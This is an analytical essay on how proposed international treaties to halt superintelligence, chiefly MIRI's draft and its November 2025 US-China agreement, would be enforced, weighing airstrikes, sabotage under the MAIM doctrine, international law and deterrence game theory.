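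The best-known attempt to justify a preventive strike as self-defence failed at the UN Security Council. On 7 June 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which it believed was meant for making nuclear weapons. *Resolution 487* (1981) strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and held that Iraq was entitled to redress. The Council's voting record shows fifteen votes to none, with the United States in favour. Osirak is therefore a legal precedent against Article XII, although Israel suffered few practical consequences. The Council passed no such resolution after the strikes of June 2025, but the United States had taken part in those and could have vetoed one.

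Defenders of the attacks on Iran also have arguments that would not apply to an ordinary AI project. For example, *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) quotes commentators, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, who hold that Iran has been at war with the United States since 1979. If two countries are already at war, neither has to prove that a new attack is imminent. A coalition that bombed a datacenter in a peaceful country could not cite a similar decades-long history of hostage-taking and roadside bombs.

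Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so a country that has not joined the draft treaty cannot violate its Article IV, regardless of Article XII. Members may refuse to sell that country chips, but they cannot agree among themselves to cancel its protection under the UN Charter, which takes priority over other agreements under Article 103. Bombing its datacenter would also plainly be an armed attack, so the datacenter's owner would have a better claim to self-defence than the country that bombed it.

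The UN Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it, so announcing an illegal strike in advance is probably illegal too. This is a problem for a clause meant mainly to deter.

Extending the threat of force to members is easier to defend in law than the original threat to outsiders, because members would have agreed to the rules. The African Union's founding act offers a precedent, since it allows the Union to intervene in a member state to stop war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. But lawyers still argue about whether a government can consent to force so far ahead, and the African Union acts only after a decision by its assembly, whereas Article XII would let one member act alone.

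MIRI's defenders could reply that the *Caroline* test comes from an age when a country could wait until the enemy was on the move. If a superintelligence cannot be stopped once it exists, what matters is the last moment when anyone can prevent it. Some lawyers have made this argument about terrorism, saying that a state may act in its last window of opportunity even if the attack is some way off. The argument is serious, and it may be enough for someone who is sure of MIRI's forecast. But nobody can identify that last moment, and the drafters admit that they do not know where the point of no return lies, so the argument would permit a strike at almost any stage.

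The five permanent members of the UN Security Council all have seats on ISIA's Executive Council, and the draft treaty assumes that they take part. Together, they could ask the Security Council to impose the ban on every UN member, as it has imposed sanctions on North Korea. Under Article 42 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can authorise action by air, sea or land forces if other measures are inadequate. A strike it approved would be legal even against a country that had never joined the treaty.

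Article XII mentions an appeal to the Security Council only as one possible step before force, and lets a state skip it in an emergency. Requiring the Council's approval for strikes on outsiders would remove most of the legal objections, but it would take time, and any permanent member could veto a strike on itself or an ally. The drafters would probably say that a plan to prevent extinction cannot depend on the consent of the country causing the danger. Yudkowsky said much the same about non-signatories in 2023. If approval were required, a government could still break the law openly because it thought the alternative was worse, but it could no longer claim that the treaty had made its attack legal.

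### Targets with nuclear weapons

Article XII does not mention nuclear weapons. It does not exempt nuclear-armed countries or require additional evidence or consultation before a state attacks one. The military strikes that the drafters cite as precedents all hit countries without nuclear weapons, so they give little idea of what would happen if a state bombed a datacenter in Russia or China. For North Korea, which had tested a nuclear weapon, the drafters cite sanctions as the precedent.

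A footnote to Article I, in a comment on the NPT rather than in the treaty's own text, comes closest to the subject. It describes any non-signatory creating even one ASI as "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange" and states that others must treat it accordingly. This sounds milder than Yudkowsky's position in 2023, when he ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear war, because the footnote puts the two dangers on roughly the same level.

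If the two disasters are equally bad, even a strike that reliably removed the danger from AI would be justified only if the datacenter were more likely to lead to ASI than the strike to nuclear war. The drafters do not discuss this consequence of their comparison. By this rule, a state should leave alone a datacenter with a 1 per cent chance of producing ASI if bombing it carries a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war (again an illustration, not MIRI's). The requirement that force be proportionate could support the same conclusion, but Article XII does not say that proportionality includes the risk of retaliation, and its rule on collateral harm concerns the damage the attacker does.

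The text also doesn't specify what kind of weapon the attacker may use. The drafters almost certainly have conventional weapons in mind, since Yudkowsky had rejected the first use of nuclear weapons and their notes refer to "narrowly targeted airstrikes". A proportionate nuclear strike on a datacenter is hard to imagine, but Article XII could exclude one in a single sentence. A nuclear-armed government that saw missiles approaching would want to know what they carried, and the article does not require the attacker to tell it before they land.

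## How the November 2025 agreement revised the draft treaty

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised treaty text, now called an agreement, in which the United States and China alone make the main decisions. Scher and colleagues kept the fifteen articles of the draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, its limits on training runs and chips, and nearly every word of its article on military force. But a council of two would apply that article very differently from the draft's council of fifteen.

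The table lists the main differences in article order. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) takes over most of the work of ISIA, the draft's agency.

| Article | Draft treaty | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| III, council | Fifteen members, who mostly decide by majority | The United States and China at first, deciding by consensus |
| III, other parties | A yearly conference in which each has a vote | No vote; the council may invite some of them to its discussions |
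| III, agency | ISIA, which all parties pay for | The CTB, which council members pay for and can each overrule |
| IV, permitted training above 10²² FLOP | Approved if ISIA does not answer within 30 days | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing, on site |
| IV and X, monitoring data | ISIA keeps details of permitted runs to itself unless it finds a violation | The CTB gives all its information to the United States and China |
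| V, moving chips | ISIA must have a chance to watch | The CTB must approve |
| VI, chip production | ISIA monitors it | The CTB coordinates monitoring, and the council may cap yearly output |
| VIII, research | Covers any improvement to the leading methods | Covers large steps towards ASI and threats to verification; encourages research on specific applications |
| IX, researchers | ISIA may interview them and monitor their jobs and whereabouts | American and Chinese officials may interview them; monitoring covers jobs only |
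| X, challenge inspections | A majority of the council approves | The council approves by consensus |
| XII, Protective Actions | The council reviews each one and reports to the conference | The council reviews each one |
| XIV, amendments | Any party can block one | The council can adopt one without the other parties' consent |

### Research and training

The agreement most clearly softens the draft's research ban. The draft restricted any improvement in the methods behind the leading models, while the agreement restricts improvements that would "significantly" raise ability towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed. It also lists medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling among the fields that states should encourage. Because a breach of the research ban can justify Protective Actions, narrowing the ban also removes some possible grounds for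 force, though probably not many, since an attacker already needed credible evidence that the work was aimed at ASI.

The two adverbs may allow more than the drafters want. The drafters estimate that better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year. Twenty-two improvements that each save 5 per cent would together have about the same effect (0.95²² ≈ 0.32), and few people would call any one of them dramatic. The CTB can redraw the boundary if small improvements add up in this way, but either council member can veto the change.

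The agreement no longer mentions researchers' whereabouts, but its list of monitoring methods is still open-ended, so the CTB could still track where people go. American and Chinese officials would now conduct the interviews, though the researcher's own government may watch "to ensure no misconduct". A scientist in Brazil might well find such an interview more intimidating than a visit from an agency that her own country helps to run.

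The November 2025 agreement requires stricter supervision of permitted training than the draft treaty did. Any run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese on-site inspector. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list that the CTB maintains, so that the appearance of a new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

### A complaint against one of the two powers

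On the most natural reading of the agreement, either power can block a finding of violation against itself. The agreement requires consensus for "all proactive Executive Council decisions", and its articles on the council, on disputes and on Protective Actions do not require a member to stand aside when the council considers a complaint against it. A lawyer could argue that a finding responds to an event and so isn't "proactive", but the agreement gives no other voting rule for findings, and MIRI's summary describes the council as governing by "unanimous consensus".

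Suppose American satellites spot what looks like an undeclared datacenter in China. The United States raises its concern, and China has five days to explain. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States can ask the council for a challenge inspection or a finding of violation, but China can refuse either one. Without a finding, the council cannot order more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. Article XII still allows the United States to attack the site on evidence that it alone has judged credible.

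Short of an attack, the United States could also impose its own sanctions, and its inspectors could withhold approval from every declared Chinese training run above 10²² FLOP. Withholding approval would hurt nobody and could start the same day. It would put real pressure on a government that values its permitted AI industry, but much less on one that is relying on a secret datacenter. Treaty law also generally allows a state to suspend an agreement after a serious breach by the other side, but if the United States did that, both countries would be free to race.

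Scher and colleagues cite the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow as precedents for leaving verification to the two parties. Under those treaties, a side that was wronged could easily leave. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations, and could then build such missiles itself. The November agreement keeps the draft's demanding exit clause, so if China cheated, the United States would have to give up its large chip clusters before it could leave. This makes force more tempting than it was under the nuclear treaties.

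Requiring consensus also removes much of the reason to wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions, because a government that is sure of a veto gains nothing by waiting beyond the five days.

The draft would, in principle, have handled the same case better. Eight of its fifteen council members could have sent inspectors into China, or found it in violation, over China's objections. Even if China had ignored such a ruling, other governments would have learned from it whether the American evidence was sound, and a ruling that the evidence was unsound might have prevented a mistaken attack.

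One argument for the new council is that neither power would be likely to sign the draft, because both would have had to let a majority of other states, many with no advanced AI industry, send inspectors into their most secret sites. Scher and colleagues wanted each power to get the assurance it needs while giving up as little autonomy as possible. Each therefore runs its own verification effort, using its own intelligence services as well as the CTB's information. A council that sometimes deadlocks is more useful than one that never meets, but this one would deadlock in a dispute between the two countries whose war would be the most dangerous.

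### The same article with weaker checks

The wording of Article XII changed only slightly. Scher and colleagues mostly turned "shall" into the present tense, replaced ISIA with the new bodies, and removed the stray reference to "AIAI". They also removed the council's duty to report to the conference of the parties, which no longer exists. A party may still use sabotage, seizure or military strikes against members and non-members.

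The new council weakens two checks on an attacker. Under the draft, attacks had to stop once ISIA certified that the forbidden work had ended, and no single state controlled ISIA. Under the agreement, "the coalition" issues the certificate, presumably through the CTB, and each council member can veto the CTB's decisions. If the United States were bombing a Chinese datacenter, it could apparently veto the certificate that would require it to stop. The United States would still have to stop if China verifiably gave up the chips.

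The other check is that the council may still review afterwards whether an attack was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. But it can condemn the attack only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against itself, while a party without a seat, such as India, could not.

This could matter a great deal in Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Scher and colleagues hope that Taiwan will accept inspections without formally joining, as it does under the nuclear treaties. In a hypothetical example (not the drafters'), China might claim to have evidence that a Taiwanese plant was supplying a secret ASI project, and seize the plant. Article XII forbids using Protective Actions as a pretext for taking territory. However, the council could not find that China had done so unless China agreed. The United States could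 still respond, and probably would, but the agreement would not have helped to settle who was in the right.

The agreement also makes strikes easier to plan. The notes on chip consolidation point out that chips gathered in a few declared places are easier to watch and to "disable if necessary", which they argue helps deterrence. Each party must register the location and number of its chips, and the CTB must pass this information to the United States and China unfiltered. Each country would therefore have an up-to-date list of the other's declared clusters. This list makes the threat of destruction more believable, which may discourage both sides from cheating, but it would be just as useful to a government planning a surprise attack.

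The agreement adds a far gentler measure that could reduce the need for bombing. Its list of ways to verify chip use includes hardware that would let the council switch chips off remotely if it could not verify compliance. However, Scher and colleagues think chips secure enough against a capable state may be two to five years away. The decision would also again belong to the council, so the two powers could together switch off a third country's chips, but either could refuse to let the council switch off its own.

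### The countries without a seat

The revision greatly reduces other governments' influence. Under the draft, they could elect ten of the fifteen council members, and any one government could block an amendment. Under the agreement, they may only recommend amendments, and the council can adopt any amendment it chooses. For example, the United States and China could agree to cut the chip limit from sixteen H100s to four, and every other party would have to comply or give up its large chip clusters and leave the agreement.

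The council can admit new members, and Scher and colleagues expect it to admit some countries with particular power or influence over AI. But each new member would add another veto, so sharing power more widely would make it harder for the council to act. A council of five, for example, could act on a complaint against one of its members only if all five agreed, including the accused.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They concede that nobody knows how long it would then take to reach ASI. On these estimates, the coalition could begin without universal membership but would have perhaps two years to bring in the other capable countries or stop them.

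Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join because of the two leaders' influence and the benefits of membership, which include security and access to AI infrastructure. If persuasion failed, members would cut off a state's supply of chips and chip-making machines and could impose sanctions. The agreement would still let a non-member rent monitored chips in a member's datacenter, though they say the coalition could stop that too. They are confident that the coalition could either absorb other AI developers or "sufficiently suppress" their work.

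According to one note on the chip rules, an incentive to join is that members can make and own chips "without a protective response from other states". Taken literally, this means that a non-member might be attacked just for owning chips. Article XII is narrower, because it requires evidence of work aimed at ASI. A non-member would be rash to rely on that requirement, however, since it would have no right to reply to an accusation. The note comes close to the 2023 article, which treated construction alone as reason enough for a strike.

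### What the shorter versions leave out

Scher and colleagues put the agreement in an appendix to their paper and describe it in the main text. The abstract mentions verification but not enforcement. For enforcement, the main text starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions and adds that countries could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of ASI. It compares this with past cases in which countries "intervened" to stop violations of arms control agreements. A reader could take these words to mean a computer virus, a naval blockade or an air raid.

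The appendix removes the doubt, because its notes on Article XII explicitly mention airstrikes. Someone who read only the main text would not learn this, or that a single party may attack on its own evidence and the other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues discuss these provisions openly in the appendix, which is part of the same document. But in the main text, which is all that most people will read, they describe the most controversial part of their proposal the most vaguely.

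MIRI's May 2026 summary is more explicit about military force than the main text is. Without using the word "airstrike", MIRI writes that the agreement acknowledges the right of states to carry out "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" against facilities developing ASI if other methods are ineffective.

The summary makes the restrictions sound tighter than they are. It says that states must refrain from force except in emergencies or "after exhausting the alternatives", but the agreement requires only that some other measures come first. The summary also mentions the review of military action, but not that the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. It omits the promise not to retaliate, even though this is one of the main ways the agreement is supposed to keep a strike from becoming a war.

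MIRI now presents the agreement as a way to "avert military conflict". It argues that states which understand the danger from superintelligence may attack each other's AI projects even without an agreement, and that an agreement gives them alternatives, such as verification between rivals, a way to settle disputes and an orderly procedure for leaving. In 2023 Yudkowsky had presented a halt as worth the risk of war, whereas MIRI in 2026 says that a halt reduces a risk of war that already exists.

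This argument is sound only if governments would otherwise be frightened enough to attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and governments with so little fear of ASI are unlikely to bomb datacenters to prevent it. MIRI can reply that the agreement should be judged in a world where governments are willing to sign it. By then their leaders would be afraid, and frightened nuclear powers with no inspectors and no agreed limits would be in great danger of starting a war by mistake. In that world, the agreement could well make war between its members less likely. It does less to prevent war with a country that stays outside and isn't afraid, because that country faces the threat of force but isn't covered by the inspections or the dispute procedure.

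The academic version of Scher and colleagues' paper appeared two months later in the proceedings of the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), dated 15 July 2026. The proceedings print only the main text and refer readers to the full paper online for the appendices, so they contain no revision of Article XII, which is in an appendix. Scher and colleagues added one word and one hyphen to the paragraph on enforcement. They also mentioned a public statement from late 2025 that calls for a ban on superintelligence. Readers of the proceedings will learn that states may "disrupt" ASI projects, but will need the full paper to find out how.

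### Political will and the staged path

Scher and colleagues accept that no government wants the agreement now, but argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to move them. MIRI's summary adds that people often say a policy lacks political will right up until support suddenly appears. A crisis or near miss, strong public demand or better-informed officials could change governments' positions quickly, and they would then need a text ready to negotiate.

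That is a good reason to write the text now, since drafting takes little effort and negotiators in a crisis have little time. It is a weaker reason to expect this text to succeed, because a near miss might persuade one government to seek a halt and another to take over its AI companies and race ahead. Enforcing an agreement also takes more political will than signing one, because enforcement may mean attacking a nuclear power.

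Scher and colleagues also describe how governments could approach the agreement in stages, though they call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The American and Chinese heads of state would first issue a joint declaration. Each country would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on the other's power grids, hospitals, banks or election systems. This would build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. The two countries would also start to track chips and AI research, publish some of what they learned, and fund research on verification.

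In the second stage, the two governments would open secure channels between their senior AI and cybersecurity officials. Once a year, the governments would tell each other in confidence what their most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware runs them, and where their datacenters are. They would also give notice of major training runs, but would keep the models and algorithms secret.

Regular talks or an emergency hotline between Washington and Beijing would fit into these early stages. Scher and colleagues put AI hotlines on a separate list of things governments could do immediately. Such contacts could prevent misunderstandings and give each side some practice in checking the other's claims, but they would not stop any training runs.

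According to MIRI's summary, the two countries would next negotiate verifiable limits on training and test the inspection methods together, then turn the results into the full agreement. Other countries would join, and the international community would try "to persuade the holdouts". The summary doesn't mention sanctions or force at this stage, although holdouts are the countries Yudkowsky had in mind in 2023.

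The first two stages set no limits, so there is nothing to enforce. This makes them much easier for governments to accept. A government can exchange information about its datacenters without deciding whether it would ever bomb a datacenter, just as it could build MIRI's "off switch" without deciding to use it.

The danger is that AI progress would continue in the meantime. In a footnote to the draft treaty, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advises against smaller first steps that leave AI research running, because the treaty's drafters think the situation is already out of hand. The footnote also says that MIRI's Technical Governance Team was working on such proposals anyway, in case governments preferred them. Scher and colleagues themselves argue against delaying a pause. The longer governments wait, they write, the more chips will spread and the more likely states are to build secret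 facilities.

Arms control is often slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. Suppose the staged path took equally long, and better algorithms went on cutting the computation needed by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train at the beginning would then take

10²⁴ / 3⁹ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

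at the end. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its capacity could do that in about a day and a half. The trend may not last that long, and the drafters make no such forecast. But if it lasted even half as long, the agreement's limits on training would be far too high by the time anyone signed them. Governments that took the staged path would have to move much faster than they did on nuclear weapons, or restrict AI research well before the final stage.

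## How allied campaigners and researchers wrote about enforcement

Outside MIRI, few of the people who wanted to stop superintelligence adopted Yudkowsky's idea of enforcing a halt with airstrikes. They asked for bans, inspectors and controls on chips, and mostly did not say what to do about a country that refused. Nothing suggests that they had supported bombing datacenters before, so their silence does not mean they changed their position. In early 2025 the frankest discussion of strikes came from three authors who rejected a moratorium.

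### The compute-cap treaty of 2023

Campaigners had a full treaty text long before MIRI did. Eight months after the TIME article, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set out fourteen articles for a worldwide ban on AI systems above a fixed amount of computation. Andrea Miotti, who worked at the AI company Conjecture, took some of the treaty's principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

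Miotti's ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP, which MIRI's team would also choose two years later. His version is stricter in that it forbids possessing or using a system above the ceiling as well as developing one, so GPT-4 would have become illegal to run. Regulation starts at 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 at 40 per cent of capacity would reach in 29 days. Above that level, developers must show that they follow safeguards such as audits and risk assessments. States also promise to prohibit human-level AI, however little computation it takes.

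Miotti's definition of FLOP counts only 32-bit operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers that take up 32 binary digits each, which looks like a slip. Companies do most of the arithmetic in large training runs with 16 digits or fewer, because it is much faster. A lawyer could therefore argue that very little of the computation in a run far above the ceiling counts towards it.

Miotti writes repeatedly of enforcing the treaty, but leaves most of the details to later talks. The parties would take "appropriate measures", report where their large concentrations of chips are, and negotiate in good faith about inspections and an agency to run them. The only strong obligation applies within their own territory, where each government would have to show that it can stop a training run before it crosses the ceiling or immediately afterwards, and rehearse this regularly. That would work against a reckless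 company, but not against a government that had ordered the run itself, because it would not use its emergency plan.

The treaty's only means of enforcement against another state is talks, in which the parties to a dispute consult each other and look for a settlement by "peaceful means". Miotti includes no sanctions, confiscation of chips or military action. No article deals with countries that stay outside the treaty, which could at first be nearly every country, since it takes effect once two states have ratified it. A party can also leave on six months' notice and keep all its chips, whereas MIRI's drafts would make it give up its large clusters first.

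Miotti names one body that could use force, the United Nations Security Council. Parties must report to it anyone they suspect of building highly dangerous AI. The treaty's preamble ranks the danger from AI with nuclear war and refers to "international peace and security", which is the Council's responsibility. A determined Council could cite this to justify strikes, but the treaty does not call for them, and the permanent members could veto them. The Council is also slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported Iran to it in February 2006, and the first sanctions followed in December. In those ten months, a large cluster could exceed Miotti's ceiling many times over.

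### National laws first

By 2024 Miotti was running the campaign group ControlAI, and he and several co-authors published a much longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, to prevent superintelligence for at least twenty years. Countries would begin at once with their own laws and institutions. International institutions would then keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states or "rogue development by state and non-state actors". In the last phase, scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

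Rogue development by a state is the case for which Yudkowsky wanted airstrikes. The executive summary assigns the problem to the new institutions without describing what they would do to such a state. Its call for countries to coordinate their response, and its warning about the dangers of one that is "unilaterally imposed", suggest some wariness of force, because even a large coalition that bombs an outsider is imposing its policy. But a preference for agreement is compatible with using force when agreement fails, and MIRI has the same preference.

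Readers of the online announcement raised narrower concerns about enforcement. One worried that a company or its supplier of computing power would hesitate to use the plan's kill switch on a dangerous model, because shutting down a valuable model is expensive. The reader suggested giving the switch to a regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. Another thought the plan's main weakness was algorithmic progress, because monitoring large datacenters does little to stop people from finding better algorithms. In 2025, MIRI addressed this by proposing to ban that research as well.

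ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* puts enforcement at the end of a political campaign. Citizens and organisations would first lobby lawmakers, civil servants and the media in their own country. Some countries would then pass laws against superintelligence, which would build pressure for a treaty. Countries "must ultimately agree to enforce international rules", ControlAI writes. This order is sensible for a campaign group, because a British member of parliament can vote for a British law but has no say over a datacenter in another country. It also means that nobody has to defend enforcement, the hardest part of the policy, until the campaign has nearly succeeded.

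Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, took a more technical approach in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. His main measures are public accounting of computing power, legal caps on it, stricter liability for developers and tiered regulation. Controls inside the chips would help enforce the caps. These measures do not include military action, and he would have less to enforce than MIRI would, because his cap on training is 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. At 40 per cent of capacity, 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach that cap, and 100,000 would need nearly ten months. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on the world's largest datacenters, which are also the easiest to find. However, Aguirre would allow training runs that MIRI thinks could already be too dangerous.

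The volunteer movement PauseAI asks for a treaty and an international agency modeled on the IAEA. The IAEA can count, measure and report, but it has no soldiers and cannot impose sanctions. If a government defies it, the case goes to the Security Council, as Iran's did. An AI agency with the same powers would be good at finding violations but would depend on the great powers to act on them.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the agreements that others had proposed since 2023 and recommended a "conditional" treaty, under which development above a threshold of computing power could continue if it passed audits. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. According to the announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out*,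 the treaty would ideally cover military models too and could not work without the United States and China.

Unlike Miotti's 2023 treaty, this arrangement includes the authority to order a pause, but the institutes have no police to enforce one. If auditors from the network declared an American military model too dangerous, it would be up to the American government to stop its own project. Like Miotti's emergency plans, the arrangement is more effective against a company whose government is willing to act than against that government.

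### Sabotage without an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that treaties of this sort would fail. They thought that armies want the abilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger a pause. Each side would suspect the other of continuing development in secret and would continue its own. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged", they wrote. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

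Their criticism is fair when applied to Miotti's 2023 treaty, which has neither a threat of force nor a finished system of inspection. It is weaker against MIRI's later drafts, which have both, and it even supports Article XII. The point about armies still applies, because generals would want the forbidden abilities under any treaty.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rival states to stop each other from pursuing superintelligence alone, but they do not ask for a halt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A government that sees a rival pulling far ahead has reason to fear that the rival may lose control of its AI, which could kill everyone, or may keep control and dominate the world. Either fear is reason enough to sabotage the project. If every government knows this, none has much to gain by starting such a project.

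The attacks form an escalation ladder. The descriptions of the steps come from the paper, but the last column is an inference about how each step would look to the victim.

| Step | Examples | What the target would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | Probably nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often | A project that keeps going wrong |
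| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on datacenters or their power plants, deletion of code | An attack, perhaps of uncertain origin |
| Physical attack | Strikes on datacenters or their power plants | An act of war |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many datacenters, threats against targets unrelated to AI | A war, or the start of one |

Airstrikes come fourth of the five steps on the MAIM ladder, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they are probably unnecessary because less violent attacks should be enough. They say that a single undiscovered flaw in an iPhone could expose many companies' secrets. They also say that hiding from the more violent attacks would be hard, since a datacenter deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and spies could sabotage it during construction. The MAIM ladder ranks the means of attack, which MIRI's Article XII does not,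 but it begins with spying and doesn't include sanctions.

Sabotage on the lower steps is easier to hide because training runs often fail by themselves, and this lowers the risk of retaliation. But a government that blames its own engineers for a failed run won't learn that others will stop it, so it will try again. Hendrycks and colleagues say that deterrence works only if each side's readiness to attack is common knowledge, so states would have to advertise their willingness to sabotage while hiding the sabotage itself. Nuclear powers do something similar with submarines, whose existence is public but whose positions are secret. However, nuclear deterrence doesn't require repeated attacks, whereas covert sabotage might have to be almost continuous.

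### How sabotage differs from enforcing a ban

The theories behind bombing a datacenter differ in who decides, what triggers the attack and what the attacker wants, though the bomb does the same damage under each.

Under an agreed ban, governments know beforehand what is illegal. MIRI's limit of sixteen H100s and Miotti's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP are both published. Under MAIM, a state can expect an attack if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", and no rival has to publish what it considers unacceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems, their term for problems with no clean technical solution. A state that obeys a ban should be safe, but one that stays within its rivals' unwritten limits could still be attacked if a rival becomes more nervous.

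In practice, MIRI's treaty drafts are closer to this than they first appear, because the verdict under Article XII is still private even though the threshold is public.

The two proposals differ more in purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop work towards superintelligence everywhere, including at home, while a state carrying out sabotage under MAIM only wants to prevent a rival from winning. If the American and Chinese projects advanced side by side, neither far enough ahead to alarm the other, nobody would have a reason to strike under MAIM, and both could get closer to the point that MIRI fears. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat loss of control as a reason for sabotage, so a frightened government might attack even a rival that was behind. But they want states to compete in making chips, drones and AI for the economy, which MIRI's treaty would make much harder.

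Deterrence by sabotage has one real advantage. It works on governments that do not believe MIRI's forecast. Suppose that a government thinks a rival's project has a chance *c* of producing superintelligence, and that a superintelligence would escape control with probability *p*. Its expected loss from leaving the project alone is

*c* × [*p* × *E* + (1 − *p*) × *D*],

where *E* is the loss from extinction and *D* the loss from living under the rival's domination. The formula is an illustration and comes from none of these authors. Take *p* as 10 per cent and *D* as half as bad as *E*. If *E* is 100, the bracket is 10 + 45 = 55. A government that worried only about extinction would get 10. Fear of domination has multiplied its motive for an attack by more than five, and most of the motive now has nothing to do with AI escaping control. A coalition of states that put extinction at 10 per cent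 might shrink from bombing a nuclear power's datacenter in order to prevent it. The same states might do it to avoid being conquered.

The fear of domination also makes governments want to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a race to Russian roulette and say that a government afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

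"Superintelligence Strategy" combines MAIM's threat of sabotage with some formal agreements. It recommends understandings against burying datacenters, and inspections that would distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. It also recommends building datacenters far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. The paper pairs each unilateral activity with a shared one, matching spying with inspection and sabotage with "joint off-switches". The shared versions are close to what MIRI wants. The standoff is not supposed to last for decades, and the threat of sabotage is meant to push states towards openness in the meantime. MAIM could therefore lead to a treaty, although a state whose datacenters are repeatedly hacked may be unwilling to sign one.

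A later proposal, *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, combines international control with enforcement by individual states. An international body would control much of the world's computing power and could cut off anyone who exceeded agreed limits, which would change over time. States could also act themselves, starting with shared off-switches and going as far as "unilateral intervention" in extreme cases. They would keep that power to prevent the body, or anyone else, from becoming a tyrant. MIRI's drafters justify Article XII mainly by the danger of superintelligence, but in this proposal intervention is also a safeguard against the enforcers. This addresses fears of a world authority better than fears of war.

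### Whether fear of war is enough

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote Yudkowsky's sentence about the rogue datacenter as an example of the belief that a treaty on superintelligence needs extremely strong enforcement, and they disagree. They argue that a race would be so dangerous for everyone that, once leaders understood this, "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough".

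Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and care most about survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, building superintelligence is a bad bet even for the winner. A rival facing permanent defeat might attack first, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones. An AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's army would also be strong enough to destroy its makers if it escaped. And whoever controlled it at home could rule without elections.

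They call the situation a trust dilemma. The numbers below, from their example, show how well one state does depending on what both states choose.

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **This state builds** | 2 | 1 |

(Their own table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round if the row player's result comes first, as is usual, but then their argument would not work.) The best reply to restraint is restraint, since 10 is more than 2. The best reply to building is building, since 1 is more than 0. So a state will hold back if it trusts the rival enough. If *r* is the probability that the rival is holding back, restraint pays when

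10*r* > 2*r* + (1 − *r*), which means *r* > 1/9.

Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be "far from perfect" and still sustain a treaty, because a state needs to be only about 11 per cent sure that its rival will comply. In their view, enforcement hardly matters because neither side wants to cheat.

Another of their examples shows how easily trust fails. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that if it holds back there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. If American leaders regard a Chinese victory as no better than extinction, they will build it. Inspectors who reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent would change that decision without any threats.

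The weak point is the 2. It means that a state which builds superintelligence alone does much worse than under a treaty. A government that believes it can control the AI would put the figure higher. Replace 2 with a general value *B*, and the condition becomes

*r* > 1 / (11 − *B*), for *B* below 10.

If a state values building alone at 9 (*B* = 9), it must be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If *B* is 10 or more, no amount of trust is enough, because building is at least as good as restraint whatever the rival does. The gambler described on the book's website, who expects power and wealth, is in this position. A threat of force can still deter him. If he values building alone at 12, and the prospect of losing his datacenters cuts that to 2, he again needs to be only 11 per cent sure that his rival will hold back.

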